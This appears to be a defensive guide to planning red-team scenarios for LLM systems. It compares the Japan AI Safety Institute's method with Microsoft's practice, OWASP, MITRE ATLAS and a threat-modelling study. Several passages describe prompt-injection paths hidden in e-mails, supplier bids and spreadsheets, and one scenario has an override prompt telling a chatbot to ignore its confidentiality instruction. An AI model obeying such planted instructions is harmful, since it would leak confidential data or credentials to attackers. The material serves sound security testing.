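- **Privacy.** Company rules forbid employees to upload two legally protected kinds of personal data: sensitive data, such as medical histories, and data that includes national identification numbers. They may upload other personal data connected with their work.
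- **Robustness.** Stable answers to unexpected input are desirable, but the answers do not go directly to customers.

It rated two low:

- **Fairness and inclusion.** Employees use the chatbot to gather information inside the company. Since customers do not receive the output directly, the institute expected unfair output to have little effect.
- **High-risk and unintended use.** The chatbot has no high-risk purpose, and its output does not go directly to customers, so the institute expected little harm even from use for other purposes.

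Outside the seven, the institute rated data quality and verifiability high and explainability medium.

The institute's reasons are not entirely consistent. It set lower levels for robustness, fairness and unintended use because customers do not receive the output directly. But it rated misinformation high, even though a false answer also has to pass through an employee before it harms a customer. If employees can miss a false statement, they can miss an unfair one too. An unfair answer might also harm another employee without reaching a customer.

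The medium level for privacy is justified only if people follow the upload rules. The exercise assumed that someone had registered a confidential document by mistake, and an employee could upload a medical certificate the same way. A team should base the level on what could enter the database, unless the system enforces the rules by checking each file.

The explanation for security covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability, although one of the exercise's scenarios is an attack that overloads the chatbot until it stops. Setting a separate level for each of the three properties would have revealed the omission.

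A high level also does not guarantee a thorough test. The Japan AI Safety Institute rated misinformation high but did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true, because the exercise took an attacker's point of view. The exercise covered the possibility of an attacker planting a false document, but not how often the chatbot makes mistakes without an attack. The institute tells users to check the answers for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

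### The same design in a hospital

The following example and its levels are invented. Suppose a hospital installs a chatbot with the same components and data flows for its patients, who ask about their medicines and their recovery at home. Its database contains leaflets and treatment instructions but no patient records.

| Perspective | Company | Hospital | Reason for the hospital's level |
|---|---|---|---|
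| Toxic output | High | High | Patients do not need hacking methods, but someone in distress may ask about an overdose |
| Misinformation | High | High | A wrong dose can injure a patient, and no employee reads the answer first |
| Fairness and inclusion | Low | High | Patients differ in age, language and disability, and misunderstood instructions can injure them |
| High-risk and unintended use | Low | High | Medical advice is a high-risk use, and a patient may ask for a diagnosis when they should call an ambulance |
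| Privacy protection | Medium | High | Patients type in their symptoms, and the logs store them |
| Security | High | High | The leaflets are not secret, but a change to one could harm many patients |
| Robustness | Medium | High | Patients misspell the names of drugs, and similar names can belong to very different medicines |

Four of the seven levels rise even though the diagram is the same. The most consequential change is that no employee stands between the chatbot and the person it could harm.

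Privacy is the easiest level to get wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that a system does not need a high level of privacy protection if it handles no information about individuals. The hospital's system does handle such information, because patients type medical details into the chat window. A planner who looked only at the hospital's database would miss this, so the list of assets has to include what users type.

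Security remains high because the hospital mainly fears that someone will change its documents, whereas the company's main fear is that someone will read them. A red team that reused the company's tests would spend much of its time trying to extract leaflets that are already public.

Since all seven levels are now high, the team can no longer use them to choose between perspectives. In October 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute convened a task force of AI businesses, which discussed a similar problem with the institute's evaluation tool, whose preset questions have fixed weights. Some members wanted to separate failures that are unacceptable in any system from those whose importance depends on the use. The hospital could list a few things its chatbot must never do, such as recommend a dose above the maximum stated in a leaflet, and test for those first.

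The Japan AI Safety Institute considers it crucial to involve outside experts when a system must meet high standards of safety, fairness or privacy. A pharmacist, for example, would know which drug names patients confuse.

### Low levels and neglected duties

The Japan AI Safety Institute lists seven perspectives and writes that it is "imperative that all these perspectives are addressed in the scenarios". However, the chatbot exercise did little to address the two that were rated low. In the institute's seven scenarios, biased answers are one possible result of planted data, and discriminatory remarks are one possible result of harmful input. No scenario is mainly about fairness, and none describes an ordinary employee using the chatbot for an unsuitable purpose, such as asking it which colleague to dismiss.

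A team that rates a perspective low and gives a reason has probably not addressed it "in the scenarios". A scenario describes how a kind of harm could come about, and other people can check that description, whereas a rating only records how much the team thinks the harm matters.

Red teams have good reasons to set priorities. Their time is limited, and the Japan AI Safety Institute tells them to concentrate on the actual risks of the system they are testing. A fixed quota for each perspective would take time away from the confidential documents in the company's database, where a leak is plausible and would be expensive. Members of the institute's task force added that heavy controls delay decisions and can lead employees to use AI tools privately, which may increase the overall risk.

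The opposing concern is that system owners may rate their own duties too low. Task force members said that when a company has not seen an accident close to its own business, accepting some risk looks more rational than paying for an evaluation. They added that safety spending is hard to defend because when it works, nothing happens. These opinions come from a discussion among businesses and do not show how often owners set levels too low. But the businesses develop and sell AI systems, so they had little to gain by saying this.

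Owners also tend to notice harm to themselves. The scenarios in the Japan AI Safety Institute's final report mostly describe damage to the company, such as harm to its reputation, legal liability and lost customer trust. They include much less about the people whose data leaks or who are the subject of a chatbot's discriminatory remarks. This could lead a team to rate fairness too low, because a person harmed by an unfair answer may have no way to hold the company responsible.

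The institute requires the attack planner to be independent of the system's managers, which is a partial safeguard. In the exercise, the managers helped write the scenarios, along with domain experts and staff from information security, information systems and risk management. However, the list of roles includes no one who represents ordinary users or the people whose data is in the database.

The team should write at least one scenario for each perspective, even if its level is low, since this would take little time. A low level is a good reason to run fewer tests. For fairness, the team could give the company chatbot several versions of the same incident report that differ only in the nationality of the employee involved, and compare whom it blames. A table of scenarios against perspectives would then show which perspectives have no scenario. The team should also record the fact behind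 each low level, such as "employees check every answer", so that someone can raise the level if it stops being true.

### Comparison with NIST's generative AI profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In July 2024, it added a profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), which lists twelve categories of risk. According to Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, the profile strongly recommends red teaming across these categories both before and after deployment. The Japan AI Safety Institute consulted the profile when it wrote its own perspectives, so some overlap is to be expected. The matches below are approximate and not the institute's official mapping.

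| Japanese perspective | Closest NIST categories |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | CBRN information or capabilities; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Misinformation | Confabulation; information integrity |
| Fairness and inclusion | Harmful bias or homogenization |
| High-risk and unintended use | Human-AI configuration, in part |
| Privacy protection | Data privacy |
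| Security | Information security |
| Robustness | None of its own |
| Data quality, explainability and verifiability | Value chain and component integration, in part |
| No counterpart | Intellectual property; environmental impacts |

NIST divides some harms more finely. Its three categories for toxic output separate weapons information from abusive content. The company chatbot also had to treat abusive content differently from hacking methods. NIST distinguishes confabulation, its term for hallucination, from information integrity, which includes deliberate disinformation. This is useful because a model's own mistake and a planted document need different tests.

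A difference in scope partly explains why the two categories have no counterpart. The Japan AI Safety Institute limits its evaluation to effects on a system's users and on the outside systems and services that the system can reach. It leaves out wider effects on society, including the electricity that a model consumes. The omission of intellectual property matters more in practice. A company chatbot could reproduce a supplier's copyrighted manual in a document for a customer, and none of the seven perspectives would clearly prompt a team to write that scenario.

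Human-AI configuration covers how people and AI systems work together, including people's tendency to trust a system too much. The Japanese perspectives cover part of this by requiring that a system not easily steer its users' decisions. NIST's category applies more directly to the company chatbot, because the low levels for fairness and unintended use depend partly on employees checking its answers. A team could test whether employees do check by inserting errors into some of the answers and counting how many the employees catch.

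## Writing the scenarios

By this stage, the attack planner has a map of the system, a list of information assets and a required level for each evaluation perspective. No single person knows enough to turn these into scenarios, so the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends brainstorming sessions. In the chatbot exercise, the institute assigned thirteen people to this step: five attack planners, two AI experts, three managers of the system, two people from information security and information systems, and one risk manager.

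### The workshop

Three groups contribute in turn. The institute illustrates their work with a system in which a language model writes operating-system commands and another system runs them.

1. The attack planners name the areas of concern and describe possible attacks. They explain that a malicious prompt could make the model write any command the attacker wants.
2. Data scientists and staff from information systems or information security judge whether the attack would work on this system, what conditions it needs and how far the damage would spread. They find that an attacker could easily destroy or shut down the whole system.
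3. The system's managers, domain experts and risk managers work out the consequences for the business and for users. They expect lost sales, missed opportunities, a damaged reputation, a lower share price and lawsuits from shareholders.

Everyone then discusses the results, and the group can return to an earlier step. For example, if a manager mentions that the system also pays suppliers, the planners can add fraudulent payments to the list.

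These consequences all fall on the company and its shareholders. The worksheet has a separate field for harm to users, so the session leader should also ask about people such as customers who cannot reach their accounts during a shutdown.

Without attack planners, the group would probably list failures its members have seen, such as outages and misdirected e-mails. Few people outside security know that a sentence hidden in a document can change what a model does.

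Without the technical staff, the group cannot tell which attacks apply to its system, because that depends on what the model can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from red teaming at Microsoft. An attacker may disguise an instruction in Base64, which encodes data as a string of ordinary characters. A large model may decode the instruction and follow it, but a smaller one may not understand it, so testing the smaller model this way would probably waste time.

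Without managers, domain experts and risk managers, the group can judge failures only by their technical severity. It may then rate an hour-long chatbot outage as worse than a single wrong figure, because nobody in the group knows, as an accountant would, that the figure goes into a tax return.

The institute's three groups may still be too narrow. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that technical teams are best at finding weaknesses in models, while policy experts notice conflicts with regulations, ethicists notice conflicts of values, and domain specialists can judge real-world effects. They cite earlier research finding that most employees who red team AI have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. They do not compare mixed teams with technical ones, but this gap in knowledge is a good reason to invite a lawyer or someone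 who represents users. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests including people from other cultural backgrounds and outside organisations when the system's reach warrants it.

The order of the discussion also matters. The institute has the attack planners speak first, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible impacts and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them. They say this makes useful findings more likely. This difference is fairly small, because the institute's planners have already listed the assets and required levels. But a group that hears about prompt injection first will probably think mostly of harms that prompt injection can cause.

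Managers and domain experts can write down the worst outcomes they imagine before the planners present any attacks. Majumdar and colleagues similarly want everyone involved to state what the system must never do, because this often reveals unstated assumptions.

Participants may also defer to the planners, who know the most about attacks. As an example of organised dissent, Majumdar and colleagues cite the unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions. A workshop could give one participant the job of challenging assumptions, for instance by arguing that employees do not really check the chatbot's answers.

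### One row of the worksheet

The Japan AI Safety Institute records the results in a worksheet with one row per scenario. The table shows the row for R-6, the scenario in which an administrator uploads a restricted document. The entries are shortened translations from the Japanese.

| Field | Who fills it in | Entry for R-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of concern | Attack planners | The knowledge database |
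| Attack technique | Attack planners | An administrator uploads a document that users may not see, and users see it |
| Potential risks | Attack planners | Unintended disclosure of confidential information |
| Feasibility | Data scientists, information systems and security staff | High, because an administrator's operating mistake is enough |
| Prerequisites | The same | Too few permission checks at upload; gaps in the administrator's checking process |
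| Level of impact on the system | The same | High: confidential information leaks directly |
| Scope of impact | The same | The knowledge database |
| Business risks | Managers, domain experts, risk managers | A leak, legal liability, loss of trust |
| Possible attackers | The same | System administrators; people with permission to register documents |
| Possible victims | The same | The department that owns the information; the information security department |
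| Harm to users | The same | Leaks of employees' personal information and of company secrets and know-how |
| Evaluation perspectives | Everyone | Two marks |
| Overall risk and decision | Red team leader | High; test it |

The prerequisites are the most useful entry because they turn a general worry into facts the team can check before it attacks anything. For example, someone can find out in a few minutes whether the application checks permissions when an administrator uploads a file.

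Two other entries are weaker. The harm includes a leak of employees' personal information, but the entry for victims lists two departments and omits the employees. The scope is given as "the knowledge database", although a leak does not damage the database. The scope of a leak depends on how many people read the document and whether they passed it on. The institute's options for this field are the database, the LLM system, the company's other systems and customers. For a leak, a team should add the number and kind of people who could see the information.

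### The seven scenarios

The chatbot exercise produced seven scenarios. The last column of the table gives the number of evaluation perspectives that the institute marked for each.

| No. | Area of concern | What happens | Stated damage | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Prompt input | A malicious prompt gets round the system's intended behaviour | Leaked confidential information, improper behaviour, legal liability, lost customer trust | 4 |
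| R-2 | Knowledge database | Someone adds malicious data | False or biased answers, bad decisions, compliance violations | 2 |
| R-3 | Prompt input and output | An attacker overloads the system until it stops | Delays, higher costs, interrupted work, lost customer trust | 1 |
| R-4 | Output | Improper input leads to a harmful answer | Discriminatory remarks, false information, legal risk, lost customer trust | 1 |
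| R-5 | Knowledge database | Access to the chatbot does not match access to documents | Users read documents they have no permission to see | 2 |
| R-6 | Knowledge database | An administrator uploads a restricted document | Users read confidential information | 2 |
| R-7 | Input processing | Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable | Abnormal answers, slower processing, dissatisfied users | 1 |

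Three of the seven scenarios begin at the knowledge database, which makes sense for a chatbot that answers from documents. But R-2 covers only the effects of bad data, such as false answers. Someone could also plant a document that instructs the model to do something, such as include a link to a fake login page in every answer about passwords. The model receives the documents together with the question and might follow the instruction, so this attack deserves its own scenario.

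### The matrix of scenarios and perspectives

The marks form a matrix, with scenarios as rows and perspectives as columns. If the scenarios do not cover a perspective well enough, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells the team to develop them again.

Suppose a first draft contained only R-3, R-6 and R-7. The misinformation column would be empty, although the chatbot's required level for it is high. The planners would then ask the managers how a false answer could do harm and who could cause one. That discussion might lead to R-2.

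The main guide has a different form, which gives the team prompts before it has written any scenarios. There is a table for each of the three usage patterns, with a row for each of the seven perspectives, so the team starts with 21 rows to consider. The Japan AI Safety Institute fills in one row per table as an example. The example in the table for the model itself is about fairness, where the system gives end users unfair answers about certain people or groups, which creates feelings of discrimination. A team could use this form to find scenarios and the matrix to check them afterwards.

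In the matrix from the exercise, the institute greyed out the columns for fairness and for high-risk and unintended use because it had rated both low. Gaps in those columns would be easy to ignore, so the rule about gaps would have little effect for the perspectives that teams are most likely to neglect.

The marks also do not always match the text. R-4 mentions both discriminatory remarks and false information, but has only one mark. R-1 is the vaguest scenario, yet it has four of the matrix's thirteen marks. Its phrase "improper behaviour" could mean almost anything, so it seems to cover many perspectives. The institute lets teams add up the levels of the marked perspectives when they rate impact, so a vague scenario could rank above a precise one.

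The team could prevent most of this by replacing each mark with a few words. Under privacy, for example, it might write "a colleague reads someone's medical certificate". If nobody can think of such a phrase, the scenario does not cover that perspective.

### Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. It describes attacks and failures with an ontology, meaning a fixed set of terms and the relations between them. The table compares the ontology's five main components with the Japanese worksheet, though the matches are approximate.

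| Microsoft's component | Meaning | Closest worksheet fields |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application under test | Area of concern, which is usually one part of the system |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate, hostile or not | Possible attackers |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of an attack, the methods used in each, and the exact steps | Attack technique, in outline only |
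| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | Prerequisites, in part |
| Impact | What the attack or failure leads to | Potential risks, impact on the system, business risks, harm to users |

Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate the terms with an assistant that summarises e-mails. The actor is a scammer who sends an e-mail containing a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling the system's instructions from a user's data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software.

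A separate field for weaknesses improves on the worksheet, which mixes them with facts about the attacker. The prerequisites for R-1 are that users can enter prompts, that the system does not check input well enough and, for advanced attacks, that the attacker understands the system's architecture. Only the poor input checking is a fault that the developers can repair. A chatbot has to accept prompts from users to work.

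The worksheet is stronger in other respects because it includes a rating for how easy an attack is, a separate entry for business damage and a check that the scenarios cover every kind of safety. Microsoft's five components include none of these. A team could keep the worksheet, add a field for weaknesses and replace "possible attackers" with "actor and intent", a label that would also suit the administrator in R-6.

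Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own team's practice and do not compare operations with and without the ontology. They also say that such frameworks are often too restrictive, and they encourage other teams to use only the parts they need.

### Ordinary users and ordinary software flaws

Microsoft's red team also imitates users who run into a failure by accident, so its ontology does not require an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that producing harmful content for an ordinary user is probably worse than producing the same content for an attacker. They add that most AI safety research nevertheless assumes hostile intent.

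In one operation, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing distressed users who had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or spoke of self-harm. The possible impact was damage to the user's mental health. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, including examples of acceptable and risky replies. A security specialist could write the opening line of such a scenario but would struggle to say which replies are dangerous.

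The write-up of this case also shows how hard it is to describe a scenario without an attacker in a form designed for attacks. It lists the tactic as "Defense Evasion", although a distressed user is not trying to evade anything, and the technique as role-playing, which describes what the testers did rather than what such a user would do.

In another operation, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. Their prompts described people without stating their gender, for example a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times to look for a pattern, since one picture of a male boss shows very little. They then labelled the people in the images by hand. The published case describes the method but gives no totals, so it does not show how biased the system was.

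In a similar scenario for the company chatbot, a manager asks it to summarise a year of incident reports and say which employees need more training. The chatbot names foreign employees more often than their records justify. The manager has done nothing hostile and may never notice the pattern.

In a third case, the flaw was in conventional software. A generative AI application for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video and audio. This version let attackers trick a server into sending requests on their behalf (server-side request forgery). The testers scanned the application's services, then submitted a malicious video file. The reply contained details of internal resources that should have been inaccessible to outsiders. The developers fixed the problem by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

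No change to the AI model would have prevented this attack, and a team that tested only prompts would have missed it. A company chatbot could have the same kind of weakness in the program that extracts text from uploaded documents. A scenario might describe an employee who uploads a PDF made to exploit an old version of that program and gains access to the server that stores everyone's questions.

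### Rewriting R-1

One way to test whether a scenario is specific enough is to ask whether another organisation could put it in its own worksheet unchanged. In R-1, a malicious prompt gets round the system's intended behaviour, causing leaks and improper behaviour that damage the organisation's reputation. This is too general, because an airline, a bank or a school could use it as written.

R-6 is more specific than R-1 because it describes a particular mistake rather than a whole class of attack. It requires a database of documents, an administrator who uploads them, and users who aren't allowed to see all of them, so a team can work out whom to interview and what to check. But R-6 would still fit many other chatbots that use RAG, and it leaves out which document the administrator uploads and why anyone would find it.

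Here is a more specific version of R-1. The details are invented, but the actor comes from the institute's own list of personas:

> An employee about to join a competitor enters a prompt telling the model to ignore its instruction to withhold confidential documents. The application retrieves an incident report about a customer, and the answer describes an unrepaired weakness in the customer's network. The employee passes this on, and the customer becomes easier to attack.

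The asset is the incident report, the actor is the departing employee, and the victim is the customer. The path runs from the chat window through the database to the answer. The new version also raises questions that people in the workshop can answer:

- Does the system prompt contain an instruction to withhold confidential documents? (The developers know.)
- Does the database hold incident reports about customers? (The managers can check.)
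- Do departing employees keep their access until their last day? (Information systems staff know.)

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the team changes the scenario. For example, if the system prompt has no such instruction, the employee can ask directly, without a malicious prompt. This makes the scenario more serious, and a better filter against prompt injection would not help.

The rewritten version leaves out R-1's "improper behaviour". The team should write separate scenarios for whatever it meant by that phrase. One of them might be R-4, which already covers harmful answers.

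The Japan AI Safety Institute's final report presents the exercise as an example and does not claim that the scenarios are complete or detailed enough. After the tests, the institute recommended reconsidering which scenarios were realistic. Its annual report calls the system a prototype, but the final report describes it as already in service. If it was a prototype with few real users, the team may have had little information about how people behaved.

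### Signs of a poor scenario

The other scenarios have faults that a team can learn to recognise.

| Sign | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It would fit another organisation unchanged | R-1 | Name the asset and the route by which it gets out |
| The damage is a stock phrase | R-3 includes lost customer trust, though only employees use the chatbot | Trace each step from the failure to the customer, or delete the claim |
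| The victim does not match the harm | R-6 lists departments as victims of a leak of personal information | Name the people whose information it is |
| It combines several harms | R-4 covers both discriminatory remarks and false information | Write a scenario for each, since they need different tests |
| It assumes hostile or improper input | R-4 | Add a version in which an ordinary user asks a reasonable question |
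| Nobody could tell whether it had happened | R-7 refers to unstable output | Describe a visible failure, such as two contradictory answers to the same garbled error message |
| It depends on something the system lacks | R-5 assumes that documents have access permissions | Check the prerequisites first, then rewrite it for the system as it is |

Stock phrases are the easiest fault to miss because they make a scenario sound serious. In the Japanese text, five of the seven scenarios end with the same expression for enormous damage. It is used for both a chatbot that stops working and a leak of confidential documents, so readers can't tell from it which is worse.

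A scenario can also be too specific. If the rewritten R-1 named one report and one prompt, the team might protect that report and leave others exposed. The scenario should name a kind of document, such as incident reports about customers, and a kind of actor. The exact file and prompt belong in the test procedure, where the team can vary them.

### Drafting with language models

Red teams already use language models for later steps. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, uses them to produce variations of a prompt and to score replies. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes AI agents that write attack prompts once a person has given them an objective and a strategy, and says these agents sometimes find attacks that experts had not considered. In both cases, people first decide which harm to look for.

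Bullwinkel and colleagues think people should keep that decision. They say human judgement is needed to set priorities among risks, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. They found that models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. A doctor or pharmacist would therefore need to check a model's estimate of the damage in a hospital scenario.

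These findings are about prompts and replies, so they are only indirect evidence about drafting scenarios. A model given only the description "an internal chatbot with RAG" will probably produce something like R-1, since the description supports nothing more specific. If it were also given the data flows, assets and personas, it could suggest a scenario for each empty row in the guide's tables, and workshop participants could delete those with false prerequisites. It would still miss habits that nobody has written down, such as employees copying answers into scripts.

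The team should write its own scenarios before it reads the model's, or it may only edit the model's draft. Comparing the two lists would also show whether the model's list includes anything the team missed. A map of the system with a list of its assets and weaknesses would be useful to an attacker, so the team should give this material only to a model that the organisation already trusts with confidential information.

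## What generic threat lists add and what they miss

Deriving scenarios takes diagrams, workshops and the time of a dozen people. A team could instead start from a threat list, which is a catalogue of weaknesses or attack techniques not written for any particular system.

In practice the two approaches overlap. In its Japanese worksheet, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells attack planners to use sources such as the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list for LLM systems, both to name areas of concern and to outline attack techniques. In the English annex, it names the list only for attack techniques and calls for "expert knowledge" on areas of concern. So the seven scenarios in the chatbot exercise probably came partly from a list and partly from the map of the system.

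### Three lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that ranks common weaknesses in software. It released its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023 and the current edition in August 2026. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of AI security experts developed this edition, drawing on thousands of real incidents. Each entry describes a risk, sample attack scenarios and possible defences. The table takes the new order from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and adds the 2025 ranks and a short explanation of each entry.

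| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Hostile text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The output reveals personal or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model can do more than its task requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A flaw arrives with a model, dataset or library from outside |
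| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up computing power or money |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People rely on false output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Users obtain instructions or other text that the system keeps from them |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The index that a RAG system searches has a flaw |
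| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it |

The ranks in OWASP's list do not measure how often something goes wrong. For the 2025 edition, OWASP explained at the time, contributors brainstormed and voted. Prompt injection still comes first in 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, reports that OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", which seems to mean that existing defences prevent some incidents. That is plausible, but victims may also fail to notice or report such attacks. Either way, a team cannot infer from the rank how likely an attack on its own system is.

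MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which catalogues what attackers do, whereas OWASP's list consists mostly of weaknesses. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and includes case studies. This makes it most useful for adding earlier and later steps to a scenario. For example, a team that has thought of a hostile e-mail to an AI assistant can use ATLAS to consider how the attacker learned that the assistant reads e-mail, and what they would do after the first success. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends ATLAS for following attack trends, alongside two databases of AI incidents.

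The institute, which also calls itself Japan AISI, publishes a third list, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (second edition, April 2026), which collects attacks from academic papers and other sources. It links twelve types of attack on four surfaces (training, model, input and output) to fifteen impacts, such as leaked training data, wasted computing power and a compromised system. For each link, it states what the attacker must be able to do. Some attacks require only typing into the system, while others require thousands of queries or access to the computer's memory. A team can use these requirements to rule attacks out. In *Updates on “Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems”*, Japan AISI presents the catalogue as a supplement to its red teaming guide, to help teams develop risk and attack scenarios.

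The catalogue leaves out conventional cyberattacks, although it assumes that organisations need defences against those too. It would not cover someone breaking into a network device and copying a model's files, or the flaw in the old video-processing program that Microsoft's red team exploited.

### One entry, three systems

The following systems are invented, and prompt injection applies to all of them.

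A transport company runs a public FAQ bot that uses the company's published web pages to answer questions about fares. A city council has an internal document assistant that helps staff compare suppliers' bids. A retailer's analysts use a tool that reads spreadsheets, writes Python code to analyse them and runs it on a company server.

| | Public FAQ bot | Internal document assistant | Tool that runs generated code |
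|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A visitor who wants attention | A supplier bidding for a contract | A criminal posing as a wholesale customer |
| Path | The visitor types an instruction, and the bot insults passengers in its reply | The supplier hides an instruction in its bid, and the assistant summarises that bid too favourably | The criminal hides an instruction in an order spreadsheet, an analyst uploads it, and the model writes a program that sends out the server's database password |
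| Asset | The company's reputation | A fair comparison of the bids | The password and all the data it protects |
| Victim | The company | Honest bidders and the city's taxpayers | The retailer and every customer in the database |
| Damage | A few days of embarrassment | The contract goes to a worse supplier | Someone steals or deletes the customer records |
| Priority | Low | Medium | High |

The entry "prompt injection" applies to every column and ranks first in each, so it would give a team no reason to spend more on the retailer's tool than on the FAQ bot.

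The fixes also differ. The transport company could filter the bot's replies. The council could have staff read the original bids before deciding. The retailer should run generated programs in an isolated environment with no passwords or internet connection. A better filter against hostile prompts would help all three a little, but if the retailer relied on one, it could still lose the database if the filter missed a single prompt.

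These priorities depend on the details of each system, and a design change can reverse them. If the retailer isolates the generated programs, its scenario probably becomes a lower priority than the council's. If the transport company lets its bot read passengers' reviews, a stranger can post a review containing a false payment link, and the victims are then passengers, who lose money.

The order of the other entries can mislead too. Improper output handling fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth in 2026, but the tool did not change when OWASP revised its list. For the retailer, this weakness still lets an attacker use a sentence in a spreadsheet to steal a database.

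The Japanese catalogue is more detailed, linking prompt injection to nine of its fifteen impacts. The attack on the FAQ bot would count as a safeguard bypass by someone who only needs to type, and the attack on the retailer as a system compromise by someone who plants data for the system to read. A team could use each of the nine impacts to prompt a possible scenario, but it would still have to work out that a dishonest bid harms another bidder.

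Moia and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in the research literature. They write that researchers have discovered so many threats that it is hard to identify which ones apply to a system with a particular design. They match threats to kinds of system and give each threat a severity level, but a general severity level has the same limitation as a general rank.

### The case for lists

A generic threat list takes little effort to use. One person can read the OWASP Top 10 in an afternoon and come away with useful questions, whereas thirteen people worked on the scenarios in the chatbot exercise. Many small companies have nobody who could act as an attack planner, so without a list they may do no analysis at all.

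A list can also include attacks that nobody on the team has heard of. For the second edition of its catalogue, Japan AISI reviewed papers accepted at four major security conferences in 2025 and added 64 of them. One describes how an attacker with access to a processor's cache (a small store of recently used data) can recover what someone typed into a language model running on that machine. Few teams would come up with this attack in a workshop, and a data-flow diagram would not reveal it, because the information leaks through the hardware rather than along any path the diagram shows.

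Lists also pool experience from other organisations, whose incidents give a team building a new system some evidence about Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, the scenarios that nobody listed. Moia and colleagues mention a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT that exposed some users' names, e-mail addresses and payment details. A team that knows of this case has good reason to examine its own libraries, even if its workshop covered only prompts.

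Finally, a list gives people a common vocabulary. A hospital can ask several suppliers how they deal with each OWASP entry and compare the answers. An organisation with forty AI systems can check them all under the same ten headings, which it couldn't do with forty sets of custom scenarios. The comparison is rough, though, because the transport company and the retailer could both truthfully report that they had tested for prompt injection, even if their tests differed greatly in value.

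Lists lag behind practice. The Japanese catalogue had no entry for knowledge poisoning (planting data in a document store that the system searches) until April 2026. The chatbot exercise had included such an attack, labelled R-2, more than a year earlier. The planners may not have found it by derivation alone, since they also had OWASP's list.

### Three methods against the OWASP list

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) offers some evidence about relying on derivation alone. The study applied three threat-modelling methods to one company's system and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. Threat modelling means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. It resembles deriving risk scenarios, although a threat model need not describe the victim or the damage.

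The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 candidate papers and narrowed them down to eight. From these they chose three methods designed for generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and gives a list of threats for each group. It builds on STRIDE, a Microsoft method with six classes of threat, including tampering and denial of service.
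- ADMIn starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool. The analyst draws a diagram that includes AI assets such as prompts and models, and the tool suggests threats from MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, another collection of AI security knowledge. It also builds attack graphs, which are related to attack trees.

The system belongs to a small or medium-sized company. It reads customers' e-mails and attached PDFs, then produces market reports tailored to each customer. The diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows. The researchers concentrated on four processes that use generative AI and on the data that enters and leaves them.

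| OWASP 2025 category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
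| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine categories that applied, and the others covered four each. The most surprising gap is prompt injection, which the first method missed even though the system reads e-mails from outside. Misinformation may be the most serious omission for this company, because its product is a report and a customer could act on a false figure in it.

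All three methods also identified PDF processing and report writing as the places where an attacker could exhaust the system's resources, because both involve heavy computation and material from outside. A bare list could not have provided these specifics, which a developer can act on more easily than the term "unbounded consumption".

Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the methods and rated them. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every question, probably because it automates part of the work. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve how people use the system. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team on its own would not have caught data leaking through cloud services. The developers asked for templates, a short training session and integration with their task-tracking software.

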